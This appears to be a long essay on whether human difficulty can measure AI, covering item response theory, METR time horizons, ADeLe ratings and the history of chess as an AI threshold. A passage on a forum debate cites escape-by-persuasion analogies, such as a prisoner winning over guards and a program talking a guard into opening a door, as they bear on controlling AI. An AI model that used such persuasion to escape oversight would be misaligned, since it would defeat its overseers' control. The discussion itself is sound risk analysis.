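An explanation of difficulty is more useful if it also applies to tasks that nobody has tried yet. The evolutionary account does this poorly because nobody can measure how thoroughly natural selection has optimized a skill. People tend to infer it from how far machines lag behind, which makes the explanation circular. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* has the same problem when it argues that AI will find it hardest to catch up on the tasks that suit people best. We can measure the difficulty of multiplication independently by counting the simple operations it requires, a few million for two 1,000-digit numbers, but nobody has a comparable count for running a company.

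Erdil argues that AI should take over a task sooner if the best people are far better at it than average people with the same amount of training. Researchers can measure this gap in advance. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Events since then fit the prediction, but it wasn't a very risky one, because language models were already writing code and solving mathematics problems. The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of machine. Skill at blindfold chess varies enormously from person to person, so by this measure it should be easy to automate. It was easy for chess engines, but the language model o3 still made illegal moves in 2025.

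Narayanan suggests looking at feedback instead. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which were good. This predicts that, among new tasks, AI should improve fastest at those where a computer can check the answers.

The four sources of difficulty are most useful for predicting how changing a task will affect its difficulty. Adding a second game at the same time should make blindfold chess much harder for a person, but not for an engine that stores the games separately. Preventing a reasoning model from writing out its working should hurt its performance more in a long game than in a short one.

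It is much harder to predict from a machine's design when it will learn something new. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast by the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation would depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI proved that forecast wrong because networks learned from data what programmers could not spell out. Engineers can work out a machine's memory and number of layers from its design, but nobody can yet calculate how many demonstrations a robot needs before it can clear an unfamiliar table.

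## Can human difficulty be used to measure AI?

Predicting which tasks will be hard for a machine would be much easier if the same tasks were hard for people. Many people measure AI as if they were. The best-known chart of AI progress, for example, rates models by how long a person takes to do the same tasks.

### Difficulty depends on the solver

A task is only hard or easy for a particular group of solvers, so a full description of its difficulty has to specify who they are and what they had to work with. For example, Class A players who tried to follow two chess games at once misplaced about four times as many pieces as masters did in the same games, and Stockfish would have misplaced none.

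Psychologists who design exams put solvers and tasks on a single scale with a method called item response theory. Its standard formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

- P is the chance that a particular solver succeeds at a particular task.
- θ (theta) is the solver's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty, which is the ability a solver needs for a 50% chance of success.
- a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
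- e is the mathematical constant 2.718...

When θ equals b, the exponent is 0 and P is one half. With a = 1, a solver one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a solver two units above it 88% of the time. With a = 2, a solver only one unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. The Elo formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of b.

Researchers estimate abilities (θ) and difficulties (b) together from a record of who solved which tasks. The prediction depends only on the difference θ − b, so the units are arbitrary. But the formula assumes that each task has the same difficulty for everybody.

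### When one b has to serve for both

Suppose researchers measured the difficulty of five tasks separately for adults and for a group of language models without tools. The numbers below are invented. The typical member of each group has θ = 0 on that group's own scale, and a is 1 throughout.

| Task | b for people | Typical person succeeds | b for models | Typical model succeeds | Model's success predicted from people's b |
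|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the mugs without steam in a photograph | −3 | 95% | 1 | 27% | 99% |
| Judging whether two statements can both be true | −1 | 73% | −3 | 95% | 94% |
| Naming the country in a street photograph | 1 | 27% | −1 | 73% | 69% |
| Following a 40-move chess game from its moves | 3 | 5% | 2 | 12% | 23% |
| Multiplying two eight-digit numbers without paper | 4 | 2% | −2 | 88% | 10% |

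People find the mugs easiest and the multiplication hardest. For the models, the multiplication is the second-easiest task and the mugs are the second-hardest.

The last column gives the predictions if we use people's difficulties for the models too. The typical model gets about 2.95 of the five tasks right on average, which corresponds to an ability of θ = 1.8 on the human scale, well above the typical person's 0. This ability gives the correct total and fairly close predictions for three of the tasks. But it also predicts that the model will almost never miscount the mugs and almost always fail at the multiplication, which is roughly the opposite of what it does.

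The score also depends on which tasks the test contains. On the human scale, the same model would score θ = 6 on a test of only such multiplications and −4 on a test of only mug tasks. Exam designers call this problem differential item functioning, meaning that a question is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. They can remove a few such questions, but if most of the questions behave this way, human difficulty is the wrong scale for machines.

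### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

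The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one that requires writing code to process payments and catch duplicates that arrive from different time zones in different currencies. Human experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

METR estimates a horizon as follows:

1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.
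2. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. A program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate. It follows from this curve, where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness:

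P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the item response formula again, with a = β, θ = ln h and b = ln t. METR replaces the task's unknown difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it.

For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It should reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 1.2 minutes or less. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely give the model a two-hour task.

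METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks, and published new estimates. The range in the last column is METR's confidence interval.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
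| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5⅓ hours | 2¾ to 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the leading model's horizon doubled about every seven months. On the revised tasks, it doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023.

### The top of the scale

Estimates of a model's horizon become less certain as the horizon gets longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and without enough failures nobody can tell at what task length its success rate drops to half. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

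Human times are also scarce for the longest tasks. METR's revised collection has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates. Results at these lengths also depend more on how the data are fitted. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

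METR released new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as both rapidly improving and harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The coding results continued to improve exponentially.

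### How well does human time predict success?

Within METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI success well overall but poorly for individual tasks. GPT-5 attempted a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate on these tasks may be close to half, but it has roughly even odds of success on few individual tasks, so something other than length determines which ones it can do.

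*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. If a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, a curve like METR's would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A model's sixth attempt at a task therefore adds little information to its first five.

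Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty for AI and plotted it against human time. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but the line is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch improved the researchers' predictions of results they had held back, on all 12 measures they used.

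When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability (θ) without converting it to minutes, and adjusted the units, they got almost exactly METR's original chart (R² = 0.996). The steady growth that METR found therefore doesn't depend on reading the numbers as minutes, and the chart could equally be read as a chart of θ.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) fits this reading. No variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also have affected the doubling time.

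The choice of people matters because their completion times define the unit. Kwa, West and colleagues acknowledge in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that a horizon is always relative to the tasks and to the skill and background knowledge of the people timed. METR's contractors had never seen the projects before, so a task rated at two hours takes a new hire that long but may take someone who knows the code much less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample of people small and biased and doubts that it can support forecasts about human jobs.

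### Other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For tasks that involved understanding a video, METR found little correlation between human time and success, so a horizon meant little there. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work in which Matthias Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a poor predictor of success across a broad range of office and other work.

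Success rates on real work vary just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Longer tasks were harder, as METR's method assumes. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while the kind of work could change it by 54. (Part of that larger difference may still be length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.)

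In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such figures to estimate the length of real task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Some of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure the tasks. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders METR timed, so a task that METR would list at 160 minutes might take a company's own specialist 16 minutes. Even that difference would leave a gap of three or four times. The rest presumably reflects the difference between tasks that a program can score and work that has unclear goals, involves other people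 and has no agreed end point.

### A time horizon for blindfold chess

METR's task collection doesn't include blindfold chess, but applying its method to blindfold chess shows the problem with using human time to measure the difficulty of such tasks. Suppose the task is to hear the first n moves of a game and reply with a legal move. This meets METR's basic requirements because a program can score the answer and n can vary.

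The human time is harder to determine. In ChessArena, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after 72 moves on average and its failures after 112. If a master hears the moves at three seconds each, as in Campitelli and Gobet's experiments, those averages correspond to about four and six minutes. If the master plays the game at half a minute a move, they correspond to 36 and 56 minutes. The model's horizon might therefore be around five minutes or three-quarters of an hour, depending only on whether the master hears the moves or plays the game.

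Beginners wouldn't affect the result much, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If nine people out of ten lost track of the position and the tenth answered correctly after ten minutes, the task would count as a ten-minute task, just as it would if all ten had done the same.

Human time also doesn't reflect the effect of taking the board away. In Monaco, grandmasters played their rapid and blindfold games at about the same speed, so the two kinds of game would have nearly the same human time, and METR's curve would predict the same success rate for both. That prediction is right for Stockfish, which has no 50% horizon in either case because it never loses track of the position, but wrong for the language model o3, which made more illegal moves without the board.

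METR's usual set-up lets models run programs, which would remove the problem without showing that a model can play blindfold. The test would mostly measure whether the model loaded a chess library.

Large displays are also hard to measure by human time. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand solvers could share them. Timur Gareyev's record display of 48 games lasted about 19 hours, but 48 copies of a model could each play one game. By METR's rule, the display would count as 48 tasks of about 24 minutes each, even though most of the difficulty for Gareyev came from keeping all 48 games in his head at once.

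*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks that take people a very long time take AI very little, while some simple problems in spatial reasoning or everyday physics are quick for people and hard for AI. How long people take can't explain AI's success at either kind of task.

### Failing at easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, examined whether language models had at least become reliable on questions that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of three model families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They estimated how hard each question was for people and classified each response as correct, wrong or avoidant (such as a refusal to answer).

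Models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty partly predicted their performance. But even on the easiest questions, the models could not be relied on to make no mistakes. The newer models had improved mostly on hard questions. They also avoided fewer questions than the older ones, and often gave a wrong answer where an older model would have given none.

This matters for anyone who checks a model's work by sampling. With the models of that time, success on hard questions didn't justify as much confidence about easy ones as it does with a student. A teacher who sees a student solve a difficult equation can reasonably skip the simple sums.

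Those models are now several generations old, and arithmetic is no longer a good example, since the leading models of 2026 can multiply long numbers. Later work has found more agreement between human and machine difficulty than the paper might suggest, since reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. But models still have no completely safe zone. Even the best systems miss some of the questions on *Humanity's First Exam*, which are easy for most adults.

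### Rating what a task demands

Researchers can rate the abilities a task requires instead of how hard people find it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It uses written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, knowledge of different subjects, and features such as how unusual the question is.

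*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covers 16,108 text questions from 20 existing benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings in all. A model gets a profile of its abilities on each scale rather than a single score. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so the levels work like b, the difficulty term in the item response formula.

In the invented example, this would let the multiplication and the mugs differ in kind as well as in amount. A model could have a high level for calculation and a low one for perception, and nobody would have to average the two into θ = 1.8. (ADeLe's first version has only text questions, so it couldn't actually include the mugs.)

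The ratings show what a benchmark tests, for example whether a supposed reasoning test mostly requires specialised knowledge. They also serve as input to an assessor, a program that predicts whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicted well even for tasks and benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the results it was trained on.

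The scales still rate a question by what humans think it requires, and a machine may not need the same things. A rubric would probably rate blindfold chess as demanding for memory and spatial reasoning. Stockfish meets the memory demand with 32 bytes and doesn't need spatial reasoning in any human sense. A language model has the moves in its input and needs a reliable way to combine them, an ability that the usual names for human abilities don't quite describe.

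### An index without human times

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't use human difficulty. It combines the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. The index can link benchmarks that have no questions in common because models have usually been tested on several benchmarks.

This avoids the need to time people, and the index can cover far more kinds of task than METR's collection. But, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the scores have no meaning outside the index. A model with a higher score is generally more capable, but nobody can tell from a ten-point gap what extra work the better model could do.

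People try to convert index points into hours. Among the models METR tested, according to Naam, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so ten points would mean tasks four times as long. This agreement is evidence that the two measures track the same general progress, although they share software benchmarks and many models. The conversion can fail badly for tasks unlike those on the benchmarks. In Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI and Google, the converted horizons were more than 30 times too long.

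A single index also has the same weakness as the single θ in the invented example. It can accurately summarize a model's average performance but mispredict its performance on almost every unusual task.

### Performance and competence

All these measures are based on what a solver did, but a solver can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker who stumbles over a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar.

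In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to image-recognition programs. These programs will confidently label a picture of meaningless static as an animal or an object, which no person would do. But many of them have to choose a label from a fixed list and can't answer that the picture is static. In earlier experiments, Firestone and a colleague gave people similar pictures and a choice of labels, and people picked the machine's label far more often than chance. So part of the difference between people and machines came from the answers each was allowed to give.

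Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or using a different version of the task for each when an identical one would test something irrelevant. An identical test isn't always fair, even though using different versions can look like cheating. For example, a FEN line contains a complete chess position, but most beginners would play better from a picture of the board.

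For blindfold chess, a fair comparison needs four conditions:

- **The same input.** Both players get only the moves, in the same notation. If the model can look back at the whole list, the person should have it in writing.
- **The same aids.** Neither gets a list of legal moves or a chess program, and if the model can write out the board, the person should have pencil and paper.
- **The same time.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a minute on the clock has no fixed equivalent in tokens. The best solution is to test both at several limits and see whether the result changes.
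- **The same scoring.** An illegal move counts the same for both, with the same number of retries.

A comparison under these conditions would measure how well each follows a game with equal help. To find out whether a model understands chess at all, a researcher would instead look for the conditions in which it does best. Changing the prompt format or providing a list of legal moves has altered chess scores by tens of percentage points, so one failure is weak evidence about a model's competence.

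Success can also be misleading, because a model that picks from a list of legal moves can finish a game without tracking where the pieces are.

METR meets some of these conditions. Its contractors and models generally get the same instructions and tools, and the same program scores both. But people with relevant experience and plenty of context normally do such work, so even a fair test may overstate how well models would compare with them on the job.

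### When to use human difficulty

The main advantage of human difficulty as a measure is that people can understand it. An employer has some idea what three hours of a programmer's time is worth, but not what 150 points on an index are worth. Human time also measures very different tasks in the same unit, and it is directly relevant to which jobs people might hand over to AI.

Human difficulty works best as a measure of AI when the question is whether AI can replace human work within a single field, and when AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR's software tasks mostly fit this description. Human completion times on these tasks are therefore good enough to compare models and measure how fast they improve, even if each model's estimated time horizon could be wrong by a factor of two.

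Time horizons are much less useful for deciding whether a model can do one particular task. For example, among tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third. A small trial on the actual work is a better guide than any time horizon.

Human difficulty can't measure AI at all when the machine solves a task in a way that removes what makes it hard for people. The clearest example is a chess engine, which stores the board in memory, and a calculator is another. Human difficulty also can't be used for tasks that people haven't completed. Nobody could have assigned a human solving time to the historical ciphers that AI solved in 2026, because no person had solved them.

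In a new field, researchers can test human difficulty as a measure before they rely on it. They can give the same varied set of tasks to people and machines, estimate difficulty separately for each group, and check whether the two rankings agree. METR in effect made this check for its video tasks and found the human times to be little help.

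## Do feats that look like magic make good thresholds for AI?

Some people judge machines by a threshold rather than on a scale. They choose one task in advance, and any machine that completes it counts as having reached a certain level of ability. A threshold is easy to explain, and the first tasks people think of are usually astonishing human feats. Expertium's June 2025 post collects such feats, and for decades many AI researchers treated winning at chess as a threshold.

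### The argument from human feats

Expertium was answering a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, who had argued that a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything very strange because "intelligence is not magic". The answer has three steps:

1. No amount of intelligence can override the laws of physics. Expertium grants this.
2. People call a feat "magic" long before it comes anywhere near those laws. Other people can already perform feats that most of us would have called impossible.
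3. If human intelligence can do this much, we should expect a more capable AI to do things that look like magic to us.

The five examples are Trevor Rainbolt locating photographs, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán running a drug empire from prison, Stephen Wiltshire drawing New York, Magnus Carlsen playing blindfold, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuading two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone.

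Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but people draw different lessons from it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to argue that superintelligence has limits. In 2017 the company DeepMind revealed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in under 24 hours without studying any human games and then decisively beat the chess engine Stockfish. But it lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, and it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries.

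The post also estimates how AlphaZero would do without its queen. It puts the program at about 3500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1500. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 would then score more than 99% against it. This assumes that each pawn's worth of handicap lowers the rating by the same amount, however large the total handicap, and an engine trained for such games might do much better. But the post is right that a big enough disadvantage can outweigh any amount of skill.

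Chess may also understate what extra intelligence can do. A superhuman program can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play leads to a draw, but it beats everyone at chess. A note under the forum post suggests extending the comparison to Go and then to activities with even more room for strategy, where a large advantage in intelligence might matter more.

The first two steps of Expertium's argument are enough to answer the blog reader, because they show that an AI can obey every law of physics and still astonish us. But they don't establish the third step, which also depends on the assumption that the feats come from intelligence, so that a more intelligent machine could do more of them.

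### Do the feats come from intelligence?

Cole Wyeth disputed that assumption in the comments under Expertium's post because he thought most of the examples showed what people can do in a narrow field after enough experience. Chess engines can beat several people at once, presumably including Carlsen, without seeing a board, but nobody thinks they are smarter than Carlsen.

Research on chess memory supports Wyeth, finding that masters owe their blindfold skill to long practice at chess and not to an unusually good memory. Another commenter, ChristianKl, argued that Carlsen's blindfold play wasn't a separate talent, since anyone who reads many moves ahead already has the skill. That is roughly true of playing one game, but much less true of playing several at once.

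Adele Lopez objected that the Rainbolt video was cherry-picked, and Lukas Finnveden questioned the two examples that Expertium considers most relevant to controlling AI, Guzmán and Voss. Finnveden quoted an account in which Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates brought suitcases of cash to the prison for bribes. Finnveden also suspected that surrender is often the sensible choice for robbers surrounded by police, who won't let them trade hostages for an escape. If so, Voss talked frightened people into doing what was best for them, which is impressive but easier than talking them into something harmful.

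Expertium replied that intelligence includes skills that IQ tests don't measure, such as persuasion and navigating a network of people, many of them enemies. Expertium accepted that an AI confined to a computer wouldn't have Guzmán's money but doubted that this would matter much. The commenter quetzal_rainbow offered a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

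Wyeth thought that AI probably would do things that look like magic, but that these examples gave little reason to believe it. Other commenters doubted that the word "intelligence" mattered so much. One, Mis-Understandings, wrote that people fear AI because it may develop dangerous abilities, even if by brute force. Zack M. Davis concluded from Wyeth's objection that if training networks on narrow problems produces superhuman abilities, those abilities could change the world without anyone building a general intelligence.

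This argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on inferring anything about the mind behind a feat. A program that could talk almost any guard into opening a door would be dangerous even if it couldn't do arithmetic. But the argument also requires judging each ability separately, since skill at blindfold chess is no evidence of how persuasive a program is.

### Having all the skills at once

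In the second-highest-rated comment, Viliam argued that one person with one extreme skill is close to business as usual, but a machine with all of these skills at once would not be. It could also use them many times in parallel by running on more computers. Viliam concluded that either there is some human ability that AI can never acquire, or AI can become extremely powerful.

AI might match every human skill, but only in separate programs, after a long time, or at a cost few could pay. Wyeth raised several of these doubts and asked whether any very clever person had ever acquired several seemingly magical abilities.

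Expertium answered that language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields, so a model with more than one magical ability would be a straightforward next step. Evidence since then points in that direction. By mid-2026, leading general-purpose models could multiply nine-digit numbers, and systems built from them had played whole games of chess from the moves alone. They were still far weaker at chess than a dedicated engine, but a language model that can run programs can run Stockfish, so it doesn't have to learn every skill itself.

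A person can run a chess engine like Stockfish, just as an AI can. Wyeth pointed out that anyone can imitate Wiltshire with a camera and Carlsen with an engine, and that doing so secretly wouldn't give them much power. Some of these feats are impressive but no longer very useful, because cheap tools do the same job.

John Huang compared AI to corporations and states, which can already hire people with almost any skill. Davidmanheim replied that an organization can't copy its best people or make them work faster than humans do, and usually manages projects badly. Viliam added that a company that hired Elon Musk would get at most 16 hours a day from him, while an AI with his skills could run a thousand copies of itself. On this view, AI's advantage over a well-equipped group of people would come from speed and numbers, and watching one person perform one feat is a poor way to estimate either.

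### Does the wonder lie only in the human brain?

Bunthut objected instead that everyone knows computers can store a view of a city, so the "magical" part of Wiltshire's feat is that a human brain did it. Blindfold chess is similar, though it may take a little knowledge to see this. Bunthut concluded that not even the most naive person would use such feats as a threshold for AI.

Probability theory gives a precise version of this objection. Suppose we want to know whether a player is strong, and we learn that the player has finished a blindfold game without an illegal move. Then

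new odds = old odds × P(feat | strong player) / P(feat | weak player).

How strongly a feat indicates skill depends on how much more likely skilled players are to manage it than unskilled ones. Suppose that 90% of masters could finish a blindfold game legally, but only 1% of casual players could. (These numbers are invented.) The ratio of the two probabilities is 90, so if the odds that a stranger is a master were 1 to 100, seeing them finish such a game would raise the odds to 90 to 100, or nearly even. A chess engine finishes every game legally whether it is strong or weak. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and seeing an engine finish a game does not change the odds that it is strong.

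Bunthut's claim that blindfold chess is no harder than normal chess was wrong for several of the leading language models of 2025. The reasoning models in ChessArena, for example, made fewer legal moves without the board. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper that founded computer chess, Shannon (1950) dismissed designing a machine that merely plays legal chess as trivial. He was right about programs with a stored board, but 75 years later, much more versatile machines couldn't reliably play legal chess.

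Perfect memory isn't enough for blindfold chess, though Bunthut considers it the only extra ingredient in Wiltshire's feat. A language model can lose track of a bishop even when every move is in its input.

These failures don't support Expertium's argument either. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer questions on most subjects far better than any chess master, but it was worse than many hobby players at following a chess game from the moves alone. Stockfish follows any game perfectly but can't do anything outside chess. A machine can therefore have either blindfold chess skill or general ability without the other.

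Well-informed people have used ordinary chess as a threshold for AI, though Bunthut may be right that nobody would use blindfold chess as one today.

### Chess as a test of intelligence

Audiences once paid to see the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was operating it, partly because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a machine able to win at all could just as easily be made to win every time, which, as Shannon points out, doesn't follow. No chess program has ever met Poe's threshold for being a machine, which was to be unbeatable.

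Shannon thought chess was an ideal problem for a computer because its rules and goal are exact and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Perfect play was out of reach, because searching every line to the end would mean examining about 10¹²⁰ of them. But a machine might play skilfully, and most people thought skilful play required thinking. If a machine managed it, Shannon wrote, we would have to either accept that a machine can think or narrow our idea of thinking.

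Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, had bolder expectations. Their *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) published an address Simon had given in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

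In 1958 Newell and Simon also wrote, with J. C. Shaw, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. This claim about what success would mean is separate from the forecast of when it would come, which was 30 years too early. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an exchange of emails, Rapaport and Simon (1998) discuss where the forecast first appeared. Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

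Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines, when he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Chess players and engineers did little better. Scientific American (1990) reports that in January 1988 a journalist asked Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In 1990 two teams of experts studied how programs improved when they searched further ahead. According to Regan, Hans Berliner's team concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge wouldn't produce a world champion in the foreseeable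 future. The other team, which built Deep Thought, expected a deeper search to reach a rating of 3400.

| Who | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in a match after almost 40 |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Only a program with general intelligence will beat everyone | Programs that do nothing else are far stronger than any person |
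| Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | One did so ten months later |
| Berliner's team, 1990 | Deeper search alone won't reach championship level in the foreseeable future | Deep Thought's successor did so in seven years, with deeper search and a good deal of added chess knowledge |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | Deeper search will reach 3400 | That successor beat the champion but was well short of 3400 |

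These people knew as much about computers or chess as anyone alive, and they still erred in both directions. Even with an exact definition of success at chess, they couldn't tell what a machine would need to achieve it.

### One game, two conclusions

IBM's Deep Blue succeeded Deep Thought. According to the Washington Examiner, it could examine 200 million possibilities a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes an average move took. On 10 February 1996 it won the first game of a match against Kasparov.

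In that game, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for what Kasparov thought was a long-term advantage it couldn't have calculated to the end. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he calls the move wonderful and extremely human, and describes it as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion from the same victory. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter for an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since there can be more than one way to play chess, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

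Kasparov recovered and won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in a second match, finally passing the threshold that Simon and Newell had set.

But it isn't clear that Deep Blue played any better in 1997, when it won, than in 1996. Regan estimated both players' ratings from the quality of their moves alone, as judged by a later engine. His estimates for Deep Blue were 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, and for Kasparov 2610 and 2585. The margins of error are around 200 points, and the method may favour a machine because it gives higher ratings for moves that another engine would choose. Still, the estimates show no large improvement between the two matches, although the public verdict changed completely.

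Six games are too few to settle which player is stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. A player rated 100 points lower would still win about one match in ten. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov proved that a computer could beat the champion under match conditions, but only later programs proved that computers were reliably better. Engines now have ratings far above 3000, while Carlsen's peak was 2882.

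### The AI effect

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a habit called the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck found it throughout the history of AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss each success as just computation as soon as they understand how it works.

On one view, critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. People believed that chess required thought, but after a computer won, critics said it never had. Hofstadter turned to music and literature as tests instead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord considered chess reducible to mathematical operations and proposed a test of creativity, such as writing fiction. Language models now write fiction on request, and people still disagree about whether they are intelligent. If critics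 reject every test that a machine passes, no machine can ever show that it is intelligent.

On the other view, the critics had made a mistake about chess and corrected it. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compares Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one. Bunthut makes the same kind of argument against the blindfold example.

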